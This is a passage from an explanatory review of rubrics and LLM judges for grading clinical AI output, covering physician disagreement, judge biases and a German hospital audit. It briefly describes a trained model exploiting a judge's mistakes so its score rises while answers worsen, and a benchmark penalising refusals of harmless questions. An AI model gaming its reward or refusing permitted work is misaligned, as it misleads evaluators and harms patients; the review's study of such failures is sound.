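| **Score** | | **65** | **80** | **70** |

Note A's score is (5 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0) / 10, or 65%. Note B lacks only the allergy and scores 80%. Note C records the allergy but has no follow-up plan, and scores 70%. A hospital that accepted every note scoring at least 75% would accept B and reject C, although B could lead the next doctor to prescribe a drug that kills the patient.

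Negative points can correct this. If the rubric also takes away 8 points for leaving out the allergy, Note B's score drops from 80% to 0. But the same penalty has less effect in a longer rubric. If the rubric offered 40 positive points instead of 10 and the note earned all but the 2 for the allergy, it would score (38 − 8) / 40, or 75%, and pass again.

Penalties also help catch false statements, which a rubric made only of rewards can miss. A note that met every criterion in the table would score 100% even if it also reported a cancer that the patient never had. HealthBench takes points away for such errors, but only if a physician anticipated them. Some penalties can apply to every case. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of systems that summarise medical research, subtracts 3 points for recommending a treatment for a specific patient and 2 points for refusing a harmless question.

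The other solution is automatic failure. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes PhysicianBench, which tests models on 100 tasks in a simulated health record system. The tasks have 670 checkpoints, and a task succeeds only if all its checkpoints pass. If the penicillin allergy were a checkpoint, Note B would fail however good the rest of it was.

This rule treats trivial and dangerous failures alike, and it magnifies grading errors. With 6.7 checkpoints per task, a grader that wrongly failed 5% of them would reject about 29% of perfect outputs. PhysicianBench reduces this risk by having ordinary software check the entries in the record where it can. For clinical notes, reserving automatic failure for a few critical criteria and giving points for the rest would probably work better.

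### Whether a model can write the rubric

Each accepted rubric in the Canvas Medical study cost about $29.50 of clinicians' time, valued at $100 an hour. OpenAI's o3 model also wrote a rubric for every case, from the same transcript and patient record, for about two cents each, less than a thousandth of the clinicians' cost. If the model's rubrics are good enough, a hospital could have one for every consultation.

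To compare them, the researchers ranked the ten notes for each case by their scores under each rubric, then used *Kendall's tau* to measure how well the rankings agreed. Ten notes make 45 pairs. Tau is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, all divided by 45. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.42 means that the two rankings put about 71% of pairs in the same order. The table gives the median tau for each version of Hyperscribe.

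| Version | Two clinicians' rubrics | A clinician's and o3's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Baseline | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| 2. New prompts and safeguards | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| 3. Structured parameters | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| 4. Detection by section | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| 5. Newer models | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 6. Switching models to save money | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| 7. Shorter prompts | 0.42 | 0.42 |

In the first four versions, clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other clearly better than with o3's. In the last three, they agreed with o3's at least as well as with each other. The researchers take this as support for using generated rubrics alongside clinicians' rubrics.

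But most of the change occurred because the clinicians' rubrics agreed less with each other. Their average tau fell from about 0.53 to 0.41, while the average for o3 and a clinician rose from about 0.38 to 0.44. The researchers attribute the fall to scores bunching near the top of the scale. In the last three versions, at least a quarter of the scores were 100%, so small differences decide the ranking. Two clinicians who agree that all ten notes are good may still order them differently.

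They attribute the rise to improvements in the generated rubrics, which is hard to reconcile with their description of the method. The same model wrote all of these rubrics, and the cost breakdown lists 823 of them, one per case. If the rubrics stayed the same throughout, only the notes and their scores changed. Perhaps the newer notes differed mainly in faults that both kinds of rubric could detect, but they didn't test this.

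One disadvantage for o3 in the comparison was that its rubrics didn't have to pass the best-and-worst test. Applying the test to them would take little work where clinicians have already chosen the two notes. The researchers acknowledge that two rubrics can produce similar rankings without rewarding the same things. The generated rubrics did worse on the first four versions, which are probably the better guide for a hospital that wants to catch bad notes, because their quality varied more.

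#### Giving the model something to work from

The o3 rubrics relied on the model's own judgment of what a note should contain, much like the checklists that judges wrote in the study by DeLucia and colleagues. Other teams give the model a source of medical judgment to work from. *LiveMedBench* (2026) starts from physicians' replies to real cases. A model extracts the advice that fits the theme of the case (ignoring advice about long-term diet in an emergency, for example), turns it into criteria and weights each one from −10 to 10. A rubric made this way can be no more complete than the reply, and a busy physician may leave out what seems obvious.

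Clinical guidelines are a more systematic source of criteria. *GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench's physicians chose and weighted criteria without giving a transparent reason for ranking one above another. It uses software to generate its own criteria from guidelines, and each criterion can be traced to published evidence. *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (2026) searches trusted medical websites and splits the results into single facts before drafting criteria. These methods should work well for questions about standard treatment. They are less suited to visit notes, which include details specific to the patient that guidelines don't cover, such as that the patient's daughter has to arrange the next appointment.

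A clinician can also correct a generated draft. For *ClinAlign* (2026), physicians revised generated rubrics for 7,034 medical questions. In EvidenceAgentBench, a script drafts the rubrics, and a suggested criterion doesn't count until a physician confirms it. Review should take less time than writing from scratch, but a physician who reads a sensible list of five criteria may not notice that a sixth is missing.

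### Rubrics as training rewards

Once software can write and apply rubrics cheaply, developers can use them to train models as well as to test them. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. GPT-4o wrote a rubric for each of about 20,000 medical questions, based on a reference answer. During training, Qwen wrote 16 answers to each question, GPT-4o mini graded them with the rubric, and the training algorithm made answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

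The researchers tried two ways to turn a rubric into a reward. In one, the judge marked each criterion as met or not met, and software computed the weighted sum. In the other, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. The single rating worked better overall, though it is harder to inspect. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each question.

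HealthBench allowed researchers to compare generated rubrics with physicians' rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues trained models on 3,500 of its conversations with different rewards and tested them on 1,000 others.

| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating, no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Generated rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
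| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Generated rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics written by a model were about as useful as those written by physicians when the model had a good answer to work from. Without a good answer, the model's rubrics were hardly better than a rating with a reference answer and no rubric. A correct answer from a person seems to matter more here than who writes the criteria, as with the reference answers that Krumdick and colleagues tested.

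GPT-4o mini graded the answers in both training and testing, so a model that had learned to exploit this judge's mistakes would also score higher on the test. Some of the improvement is probably real, though. In a separate experiment on science questions, training with rubrics raised accuracy on a multiple-choice test by up to 7% over training with plain ratings, and that test hardly depends on a judge's opinion.

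In a further comparison, the score was 37.2% both with and without criteria about mistakes, which Gunjal and colleagues call *pitfalls*. They suggest that writing a useful pitfall requires anticipating how the model will go wrong, which takes clinical experience.

One of their published examples shows how easily a pitfall can reward the mistake it was meant to penalise. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with dangerously acidic blood over the first four hours. The formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends about 150 at first because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The rubric's pitfall describes an answer that gives the full amount without mentioning this risk, and its weight is −1. For the weighted-sum method, the researchers replaced the original weights and gave every pitfall +0.9, assuming that each one describes avoiding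 a mistake, but this one describes making it. If it went into training as printed and the judge took it literally, the model would earn points for recommending the full dose without a warning, although other criteria in the rubric would still favour the smaller dose.

Errors like this do more damage in training than in testing. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts a kind of answer that a model gives 2% of the time. In a test, the mistake affects 2% of the answers. In training, those answers are rewarded too highly, so the model gives them more often, and its score rises while its answers get worse.

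Developers can make this less likely by combining rubrics with rewards that don't depend on a judge. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes an experiment in which rubrics for open questions and automatic checks for questions with a fixed answer worked better together than either did alone. A medical developer should also test the trained model with a judge that wasn't used in training, and have clinicians read some of the highest-scoring answers, since these are the most likely to benefit from a flaw in the rubric or the judge.

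## When clinicians disagree about the standard

A prompt can instruct a judge to grade as a clinician would, but this works only to the extent that clinicians agree. No doctor would want a dangerous penicillin allergy left out of a note, so a prompt can require notes to include one. But two competent doctors may disagree about whether a reply to a worried parent should have recommended the emergency department. The prompt writer then has to take a side, perhaps without noticing.

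### Where physicians split on HealthBench

HealthBench provides a large record of such disagreement, because physicians checked replies against its 34 consensus criteria. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these "met" or "not met" judgments, made by 186 physicians. The judgments cover 29,511 cases, where a case is one reply graded on one criterion, and 94.1% of cases had exactly two graders.

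The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They marked 77% of items as met, and two people marking items as met at that rate at random would disagree in only 35% of cases, so kappa is about 0.36.

Borgohain and Mariathas then measured how much of the variation in verdicts was accounted for by which physician did the grading, and how much by which criterion was graded. If some physicians were strict about everything and others lenient, knowing who did the grading would help predict whether a criterion was marked as met. If some criteria were much harder to meet than others, knowing the criterion would help.

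| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| The physician | 2.4% |
| The criterion | 15.8% |
| Everything else about the case | 81.8% |

Physicians' general strictness or leniency explains little of their disagreement. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so a hospital would gain little by looking for better-calibrated graders.

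The 81.8% includes both disagreement between physicians and differences between replies that both physicians noticed. If one reply recommends calling an ambulance, another doesn't, and both physicians grade them accordingly, that variation falls under "everything else". Judging by the disagreement rate, a little over a quarter of the 81.8% seems to be agreement of this kind, and the rest comes from physicians reacting differently to the same reply.

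Some of those reactions may be close to random. No physician graded the same case twice, so the data can't show how often physicians would contradict themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies twice. For one borderline category, they agreed with their earlier reading only 53% of the time.

The choice of criterion accounts for 15.8% of the variation in whether a reply passes, but only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagree, so rewriting the most disputed criteria would remove little of the disagreement. Physicians disagreed more about criteria with more evaluative wording, but the wording and length measures together explained only 1.2% of the variation. All 34 criteria are fairly general, so these results are weak evidence about a specific criterion such as "recommends a bone-density scan".

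### Missing context and open medical questions

Physicians had separately labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained, which allowed a more useful comparison.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only real medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

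Missing context or unclear wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, while real medical ambiguity left them almost unchanged (1.01 times). Physicians can agree that a medical question is open and that a good reply should admit it. But if a conversation leaves out the patient's age or other illnesses, each physician may assume something different. For example, a standard dose of ibuprofen is fine for most healthy adults but dangerous for someone with kidney failure.

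Those writing a judge's prompt should therefore spend more effort on context than on medical controversies. The judge and the clinicians who check it need the same facts about the patient, the setting and the intended reader. If a fact is unavailable, the prompt can specify what to assume or allow the verdict "cannot tell".

Supplying the missing context would remove only part of the disagreement. The type of uncertainty explains only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, though this figure understates the possible benefit. If the disagreement rate in cases with missing context fell to the 13.2% seen elsewhere, the rate across all three groups would drop from 19% to 13%, or by nearly a third. This estimate assumes that missing context causes the disagreement, but the conversations may differ in other ways, including which criteria apply to them. Physicians would still disagree in about one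 case in eight even when nothing was missing or ambiguous.

### One judge against several standards

When experts disagree this much, the choice of reference standard can matter more than the choice of judge. In *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text* (Chen, Wen and Zulkernine, 2025), four medical experts compared 246 pairs of summaries by Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. The summaries covered patients' questions, answers to health questions, and online consultations. For each pair, the experts chose the better summary or called a tie, and so did GPT-4, the judge.

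All four experts gave the same verdict on 19.2% of the pairs, and at least three did on 54%. The average kappa between individual experts ranged from 0.04 to 0.24 across datasets. The same GPT-4 verdicts look excellent or mediocre depending on whose verdicts they are compared with.

| GPT-4 compared with | Agreement |
|---|---|
| At least one of the four experts | 83% |
| The majority of the four experts | about 51% |
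| The majority of three experts, leaving out each in turn | 47% |
| Each expert separately | 37% to 51% |
| Two people without medical training, deciding together (three datasets) | 64% |

The 83% is the least informative figure, because the more the experts disagree, the easier it is to match one of them. If they give two different verdicts, a judge guessing at random among the three options matches one of them two times in three. Given how often these experts disagreed, such a judge would match at least one of them on roughly 60% to 76% of the pairs.

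The panel's overall verdict was a tie on an average of 48.5% of pairs, partly because an even split counted as a tie. A program that always answered "tie" would therefore have agreed with the panel nearly as often as GPT-4, which did so 51% of the time.

Leaving out one expert at a time is the fairest of these tests because GPT-4 and the omitted expert are compared with the same standard, the majority view of the other three experts. GPT-4 agreed with that majority 47% of the time, and the omitted experts averaged 45%. Chen and colleagues reasonably conclude that GPT-4 was about as consistent with the panel as another expert would be, but this is a low bar because the experts agreed so little.

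On 12 pairs, two experts preferred one summary, two preferred the other, and GPT-4 rated them as tied. Oddly, the scoring counts those verdicts as correct against the majority but wrong against "at least one expert", because no individual expert had chosen a tie.

GPT-4 agreed with the panel more often when its own choices were inconsistent. Chen and colleagues showed it each pair of summaries in both orders and recorded a tie if its choice changed, which happened on about a quarter of the pairs. It agreed with the panel on 63% of those pairs and 49% of the rest. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was drawing on different human perspectives when two summaries were equally good. A simpler explanation is that these pairs were all recorded as ties, and a tie was the panel's most common verdict.

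The study also compared two prompts. The first named coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance without clearly defining them. The enhanced prompt defined all four, gave a step-by-step procedure, and asked GPT-4 to look for hallucinations and treat factual consistency as most important. Agreement with the majority rose from 48% to about 51%, a gain of fewer than ten pairs. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is −7.7 to 15.5 points, and on one of the five datasets agreement fell from 62% to 58%. The enhanced prompt may have helped a little, but no prompt can match the majority well when the clinicians barely form one.

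### Local clinicians in Rwanda

In the Rwandan study of fixed criteria, Williams and colleagues built a firmer standard by having their clinicians discuss their scores. Five models and local clinicians had answered the health workers' questions. Six general practitioners with three to five years' experience, working in two groups of three, graded the answers to 524 of those questions. In each group, two members scored every answer separately, and the third led them in discussing any scores more than one point apart. The researchers dropped 18 items on which the clinicians couldn't resolve their differences.

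The table shows how many of the 11 criteria each of the five LLM judges matched. It also shows how strongly each judge favoured longer answers, measured as the odds of a higher score for each standard step in length (1.20 for the clinicians). The last column shows how much each judge's distance from the clinicians' scores changed, in points on the five-point scale, when the text was in Kinyarwanda instead of English.

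| Judge | Criteria matched | Effect of length | Change in Kinyarwanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 4 | 2.57 | +0.05 |
| MedGemma | 3 | 1.11 | +0.24 |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 1.20 | +0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 3.38 | +0.10 |
| GPT-OSS | 0 | 1.98 | −0.13 |

Four of the five judges' scores were further from the clinicians' in Kinyarwanda than in English, although Gemini's change could be due to chance. MedGemma, the medical model, worsened the most. The Kinyarwanda set had only 108 questions, and they differed from the English ones, so language may not explain the whole change. A jury that weighted all five judges equally was almost unaffected by the language, but it matched the clinicians on only one criterion.

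A lack of local knowledge may explain why the judges missed the demographic bias that the clinicians found. The judges had only four scored examples and a rubric that mentioned age, gender, race, ethnicity and socioeconomic status. A doctor in Rwanda also knows how an answer might disadvantage a particular patient there. Williams and colleagues think that adding Rwandan guidelines, facts about local disease and worked examples might narrow the gap between the judges and the clinicians.

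The judges agreed with each other (average kappa 0.53) more than the clinicians agreed with each other (0.32), and agreement between judges and clinicians was lowest (0.22). A hospital should therefore not take agreement among several judges as a sign that their judgments match the clinical standard.

The clinicians who graded the answers also favored those written by other clinicians. Their odds of giving a higher score were 2.65 times greater for these answers, a stronger preference than any language model judge showed for models from its own family. The local clinicians' answers may have been better suited to Rwanda, or the graders may have liked a familiar style. The study can't separate these explanations, so a judge that matched the clinicians' scores perfectly might have copied a bias.

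Cost is the judges' clearest advantage. Claude, the most expensive judge, cost about 12 cents per answer in either language, while a clinician's evaluation cost $9.17, about 75 times as much. But the low cost doesn't make a score for demographic bias useful if every answer gets full marks.

### Aiming at consensus

A hospital has to accept or reject each note, so it needs a single answer, and clinicians usually reach one by voting or talking until they agree. Combining opinions also cancels out much of the noise in individual opinions. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), 8 to 10 experts rated each simulated counselling session in Japanese. A single expert's reliability was only 0.20 to 0.26 on four of the five scales, while the estimated reliability of an average over several experts was about 0.8.

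Clinicians reach consensus most easily on factual questions. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) had physicians mark answers right or wrong. Ten of them rated a core set, with an average kappa of 0.61. After additional ratings to settle splits, only 2.0% of 19,000 answers had no consensus.

Discussion can also hide a real difference of opinion. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), experts rated AI replies about mental health after a 90-minute session on how to use the scale. On the criterion about boundaries, one expert gave 92% of the replies a 2, while another gave a mix of 3s, 4s and 5s. The first expert understood the rubric but had a stricter view of what an AI must disclaim. The researchers warn that longer discussion might have made the experts conform rather than express their professional judgment.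 Williams and colleagues didn't record the clinicians' scores before discussion, so nobody can tell how much of their consensus came from persuasion.

Comparing LLM judges with a panel also makes them look better than individual clinicians, as in the test of VeriFact. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts who rated emotional-support replies had a kappa of 0.40 on one quality, while two LLM judges reached at least 0.63 against the experts' average on every quality. The researchers caution that this doesn't mean the judges outperformed the experts. The same caution probably applies to *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), where an LLM jury came closer to the original expert panels than new human panels did. The new panels also scored only 30 cases, while the jury scored 300.

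When two graders disagree, there is no majority, which is a serious limitation of HealthBench. *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (Kaul and Khurshid, 2026) examined the 5,105 HealthBench cases about whether a reply was free of factual errors. Each case had one verdict from GPT-4.1 and two from physicians.

| | Both physicians: no errors | Physicians disagreed | Both physicians: errors |
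|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1: no errors | 3,175 | 1,050 | 246 |
| GPT-4.1: errors | 221 | 208 | 205 |

The physicians disagreed with each other on a quarter of these cases, even though factual accuracy should be one of the less subjective criteria. GPT-4.1 and both physicians agreed on 66.2% of the cases. Assuming all three were right on those, GPT-4.1's accuracy could be anywhere from 66.2%, if it was wrong on all the others, to 100%, if it was right on all of them. The physicians' average accuracy would be about 88% in the first case and 78.5% in the second. Both extremes are very unlikely, but these verdicts alone can't rule out either one. The table also shows that GPT-4.1 passed 246 (55%) of the 451 replies in which both physicians had found errors, which can't be seen from its overall agreement with physicians.

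### Keeping the spread of opinion

Researchers can instead keep every clinician's verdict and test whether the judge predicts how the verdicts divide. If three physicians in ten would reject a note, a good judge would give a 30% chance of rejection. Borgohain and Mariathas favour keeping every verdict because it distinguishes a judge's mistakes from its agreement with a minority of physicians. A hospital could then choose its own threshold, for example by sending a note for review whenever at least a fifth of physicians would probably object.

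This takes far more ratings than most studies have. If only two randomly chosen physicians rated the note in this example, both would accept it 49% of the time, making it look uncontroversial, and they would split 42% of the time, making it look evenly disputed. Ten ratings would give a much better picture but would cost over $90 per note at Rwandan rates.

A judge can be tuned on individual physicians' scores and still not predict how widely those scores vary. *AI Consilium* tuned its judge's instructions on such scores, separately for each criterion. On held-out cases, the average error fell from 0.86 to 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 3, with large gains for factual grounding and management but none for safety. But the judge still gave one score per criterion, and the single score with the smallest average error is the median, so this method favors the middle of the physicians' opinions rather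 than capturing their range.

The spread of opinion among clinicians isn't evidence of who is right. If seven in ten physicians accept an outdated treatment, a judge's prediction of 70% acceptance is correct but may still contribute to patient harm.

### Anchoring criteria in guidelines

In *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) object to using opinion as the standard at all. They argue that HealthBench's reliance on physicians could build regional habits and personal quirks into the models trained on it. They would instead link each criterion to a version-controlled clinical guideline and give more weight to criteria with stronger evidence. If two doctors disagreed about a verdict, anyone could then look up the guideline passage that supports it, and the hospital would know which criteria to revise when a guideline changed.

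*GAPS* used software to turn a fixed collection of documents, centred on a US lung cancer guideline, into 92 questions with 1,691 criteria. Validation found 90% agreement with clinicians (kappa 0.77). But only 7 of the 92 questions concern situations that the evidence partly covers, and the software discarded situations that the evidence didn't cover at all. Guidelines are thus least useful for the unusual patients about whom a doctor most needs advice. *EvidenceAgentBench* takes its reference answers from systematic reviews for similar reasons, though physicians have yet to validate its criteria.

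Guidelines can be out of date, because expert committees take years to write them. They also simplify. Kaul and Khurshid describe an 87-year-old woman with heart failure and swollen feet who often didn't take her medicines. The swelling was a side effect of diltiazem, a heart drug, and the furosemide she took for it was lowering her potassium. Her physician replaced the diltiazem and reduced the furosemide, which worked. OpenEvidence, an AI tool that draws on medical literature, recommended more furosemide in an answer labeled "guideline-directed". A judge that checked both plans against the same guidelines might well have preferred OpenEvidence's harmful plan.

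A guideline may assume resources that a clinic doesn't have. If it calls for a CT scan and the nearest scanner is a day's travel away, the best advice may be to treat the patient first. Mutisya and colleagues point to mismatched guidelines and poor coverage of neglected tropical diseases in poorer countries, and Williams and colleagues add that many of these countries have no comprehensive guidelines of their own. *ClinConsensus* addresses this problem in China with 2,500 cases from local practice, each with 30 criteria that physicians have reviewed. Mutisya and colleagues propose rules that let local context override the guideline. These rules seem necessary, but local clinicians would have to write them, so the standard would again depend on the expert opinion that guidelines were meant to replace.

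Opinion and guidelines may differ less than this debate suggests. Kaul and Khurshid traced about 86% of the clinical criteria in HealthBench Professional to a guideline or similar document. Studies of actual care, however, find that doctors follow guidelines only 55% to 60% of the time. Physicians who write criteria may default to the official recommendation and leave out the exceptions they would make for their own patients. Some of the gap probably reflects poor care, which a judge shouldn't imitate.

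Kaul and Khurshid would rather test medical AI against what happened to real patients, especially in randomised trials. This is the strongest standard for questions such as whether a drug works, and it could show that most doctors are wrong. It is much harder to apply to a discharge summary, because a patient's recovery depends on many things besides the summary's wording. It is still mostly up to the clinicians who read a summary to decide whether it is too long or leaves out something the next doctor needed.

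## Testing a judge against clinicians

Once clinicians agree on a standard, a hospital still has to find out how closely its judge follows it and whether the remaining differences would change any decisions. Pakull and colleagues published one of the most thorough tests of this kind in November 2026, from University Hospital Essen in Germany.

### The German audit

The audit used four sets of German texts that clinical experts had already rated.

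| Texts | Writer | Experts | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 summaries of radiology, pathology and surgery reports | Qwen3-235B | Three or four clinicians per summary | Pointwise, 7 criteria |
| 97 summaries of nursing records | Qwen3-235B | At least four raters per summary | Pointwise, 10 criteria |
| 35 pairs of discharge summaries | A clinician and Qwen3-235B | Four clinicians | Pairwise, 5 criteria |
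| 710 sections of letters to cancer patients | Llama 3.3 70B | Two oncologists | Pass-or-fail |

Pakull and colleagues adapted the pointwise criteria from PDSQI-9. The judges were six open models with 24 to 235 billion parameters: three versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Mistral's Magistral Small and Google's MedGemma 27B. They left out commercial models because European privacy law restricts sending patient data to outside companies.

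Each judge received three versions of the prompt. The baseline contained only the criteria as the experts had seen them on screen. The second added rules from the codebook used to train the experts, and the third added examples of judgments. In a fourth configuration, three of the judges voted as a jury, using the baseline prompt.

The results depended heavily on the task. On the report summaries, every judge's mean absolute error was significantly higher than the experts' benchmark of 0.53 points. On the nursing summaries, most judges did about as well as the experts, whose benchmark was looser, at 0.82 points. In the letters to patients, judges caught from 13% (MedGemma) to 90% (one version of Qwen3-235B) of the faulty sections. No judge reached the experts' 91% accuracy on the pairs of discharge summaries. Each set of texts was graded in only one format, so the audit can't show whether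 pairwise grading is harder in general or these discharge summaries were hard to compare.

Reasoning in text before answering didn't reliably help. With written rules in the prompt, the version of Qwen3-235B that reasons this way caught 62% of the faulty sections, while the non-reasoning version caught 90%.

### Written rules and examples

The table shows how the judges' results changed from the baseline prompt.

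| Format and measure | With written rules | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, mean absolute error | Rose for all six judges | Fell for three, rose slightly for one |
| Pairwise, accuracy | Rose for one, fell for three | Rose for all six, significantly for two |
| Pass-or-fail, recall | Rose for four by 7.5 to 10.2 points, fell for MedGemma by 9.8 | Between 16.7 points higher and 14.8 points lower |

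Neither written rules nor examples in the prompt improved any model's results in all three formats. The non-reasoning version of Qwen3-235B is the clearest example. Written rules raised its recall by 10.2 points but lowered its pairwise accuracy by 7.0. Examples raised its pairwise accuracy by 10.1 points but lowered its recall by 14.8. A hospital that used this model both to compare products and to screen letters would need a different prompt for each job.

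Written rules increased the pointwise error, even though the experts had been trained with the same codebook. Pakull and colleagues suggest that a model already has a sense of what "accurate" or "thorough" means from its training, and that examples refine this meaning while written rules replace it with a new definition the model has to apply on the spot. They did not test this explanation, but it could be tested by giving the criteria meaningless names, such as "criterion A". If the explanation is right, rules should then help, because the model would have no earlier meaning to replace.

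Alternatively, the rules may have made the judges stricter. That would raise recall in the pass-or-fail task, as happened for four judges, and increase the error on criteria such as thoroughness, where at least one judge was already harsher than the experts. Comparing average scores under the two prompts would help decide between these explanations.

### Order and authorship

Each judge saw every pair of discharge summaries in both orders. Reversing the order changed the verdict in 17% of cases for the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B and 34% for MedGemma, with the other judges in between. All the judges matched the experts more often when the clinician's summary came first. MedGemma matched them in 54% of cases with the clinician's summary first and 30% with it second. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 50% and 48%.

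Pakull and colleagues also conclude that every judge preferred model-written text, because flips toward the model's summary were more common than flips toward the clinician's. MedGemma was again the worst, at 32% toward the model's and 2% toward the clinician's. But this measure doesn't seem to separate a preference for model-written text from position bias. A judge that always picked the first summary would choose the clinician's text when it came first and the model's text after the swap, so all its verdicts would count as flips toward the model.

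Averaging over both orders of the summaries cancels out position bias. MedGemma then matches the experts in 42% of cases and gpt-oss-120b in 49%. The experts preferred the clinician's summary in 84.6% of comparisons, and a coin toss would match them a little under half the time. MedGemma therefore probably favours model-written text, but the evidence that gpt-oss-120b does so is weak. Medical training did not protect MedGemma from either bias.

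Studies of other judges disagree about how authorship affects scores. *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications* found that GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 all scored GPT-4's replies to patients above clinicians' replies on every criterion, a more uniform preference than clinicians showed. These models are old, and results for newer ones, covered later in this section, are mixed.

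### Replacing the experts with a judge

Pakull and colleagues ran a *substitution test* to see whether using a judge would have changed anyone's decisions, which agreement statistics don't show. They replaced the experts' verdicts with a judge's and counted how many changed. For each format they used a judge that had agreed well with the experts: gpt-oss-120b with examples for the pointwise and pairwise tasks, and the non-reasoning Qwen3-235B with written rules for the letters.

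The judge gave a different rating from the experts in 57.2% of pointwise decisions and picked a different winner in 41.7% of pairwise ones. It missed 10% of the sections with major or critical errors. The samples were small, so the 95% confidence interval for the pairwise figure runs from 27% to 58%. The true rates may also be somewhat higher, because the researchers chose the judges using the same texts they tested them on.

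Most of the pointwise changes went in one direction for each criterion. On report summaries, the judge overrated succinctness by an average of 1.31 points and accuracy by 0.66, and underrated thoroughness by 0.48. A hospital that relied on these scores might ask its model for longer summaries, even though the experts rated the existing ones as much less succinct than the judge did.

In pairwise comparisons, the experts preferred the model's discharge summary 7.4% of the time and called a tie 8.0% of the time. The judge preferred the model's summary 33.7% of the time and never called a tie. A hospital relying on the judge would think the model was far closer to replacing clinicians than the experts did.

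### How high coefficients hid these changes

The same audit reports agreement coefficients as high as 0.87 for pointwise grading, which is "almost perfect" on the usual verbal scale. They are this high because the version of Gwet's coefficient used for rating scales penalises a disagreement in proportion to the square of its size. On a five-point scale, a one-point difference receives only a sixteenth of the maximum penalty.

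Suppose the experts give every summary a 4 and the judge gives every summary a 5. The weighted agreement is 15/16, or 0.9375. The coefficient's formula puts chance agreement at 0.46875, so the result is

(0.9375 − 0.46875) / (1 − 0.46875) ≈ 0.88

This judge rated every summary differently from the clinicians, yet its agreement with them still counts as almost perfect. The coefficient is defensible because a one-point difference may be minor, but it is a poor guide if the hospital releases only summaries that score 5.

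In the pass-or-fail task, the coefficient is high for another reason, which is that most sections seem to have been sound. The miss rate and its confidence interval are consistent with 9 missed sections out of 88 faulty ones, which would leave 622 sound sections. A program that flagged nothing would agree with the experts on all 622 and have a coefficient of about 0.86, slightly above the judges' median of 0.84. The judge that caught the most errors had the lowest coefficient, 0.52.

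That judge raised many false alarms. We can calculate from its coefficient and recall that it flagged about 280 of the 710 sections, roughly 200 of which were sound. It could still save clinicians a lot of work, because they would find 90% of the faulty sections by reading the flagged 40% of the text. With the judges of omissions that DeLucia and colleagues tested, clinicians would still have had to read about 90% of the answers. Pakull and colleagues likewise see a role for judges in choosing what clinicians read first, but not in working unsupervised.

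They also warn that the judges diverged most from the experts on texts where the experts were unanimous. This finding is weaker than it sounds because their measure compares the judge's ratings with the full spread of the experts' ratings, so it penalises the same mistake more heavily when the experts all agree. The judges did slightly better on those texts when measured by mean absolute error.

### Newer judges

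The audit's models are weaker than the best commercial ones, which did better in some later tests. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, published in July 2026, nine judges graded short answers to 3,800 questions from MedQADE, a benchmark based on flashcards for medical students. Each question is a sentence with one gap, and the judges saw a reference answer.

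Pairs of physicians had an average kappa of 0.612 on these answers. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.694 against the physicians' consensus. As with VeriFact, it is fairer to compare the judge with single physicians measured the same way, and their kappa with the consensus of the other nine averaged 0.709. Gemini 3 Flash was about as good as one physician at this narrow task, while GPT-5.4 Mini (0.616) and the smaller models were further behind.

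MedQADE also measured whether judges favoured their own answers. Four of five judges marked their own answers correct more often than judges from other model families did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. Five of six comparisons between related models went the same way. These gaps could reorder closely matched models, but they aren't purely self-preference, because the comparison doesn't subtract each judge's general leniency. A judge that was lenient with all models would also mark its own answers correct more often than other judges did.

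The most worrying result is that most judges rarely declined to grade an answer, though they, like the physicians, could do so if they lacked the expertise. Physicians typically declined 2.7% of the time on the easiest questions and 13.7% on the hardest. Seven of the nine judges declined at most 0.51% of the time overall, and the two best never did. A hospital can't rely on a judge that rarely declines to pass uncertain cases to a clinician.

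#### Specialists' verdicts on real questions

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, tested three leading models as judges on harder material in June 2026. Physicians had put 620 questions to OpenEvidence, a commercial tool that answers clinical questions. Another 149 physicians, matched to the questions by specialty, compared pairs of answers from OpenEvidence, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on five criteria, including accuracy and completeness. The three general-purpose models then judged the same pairs.

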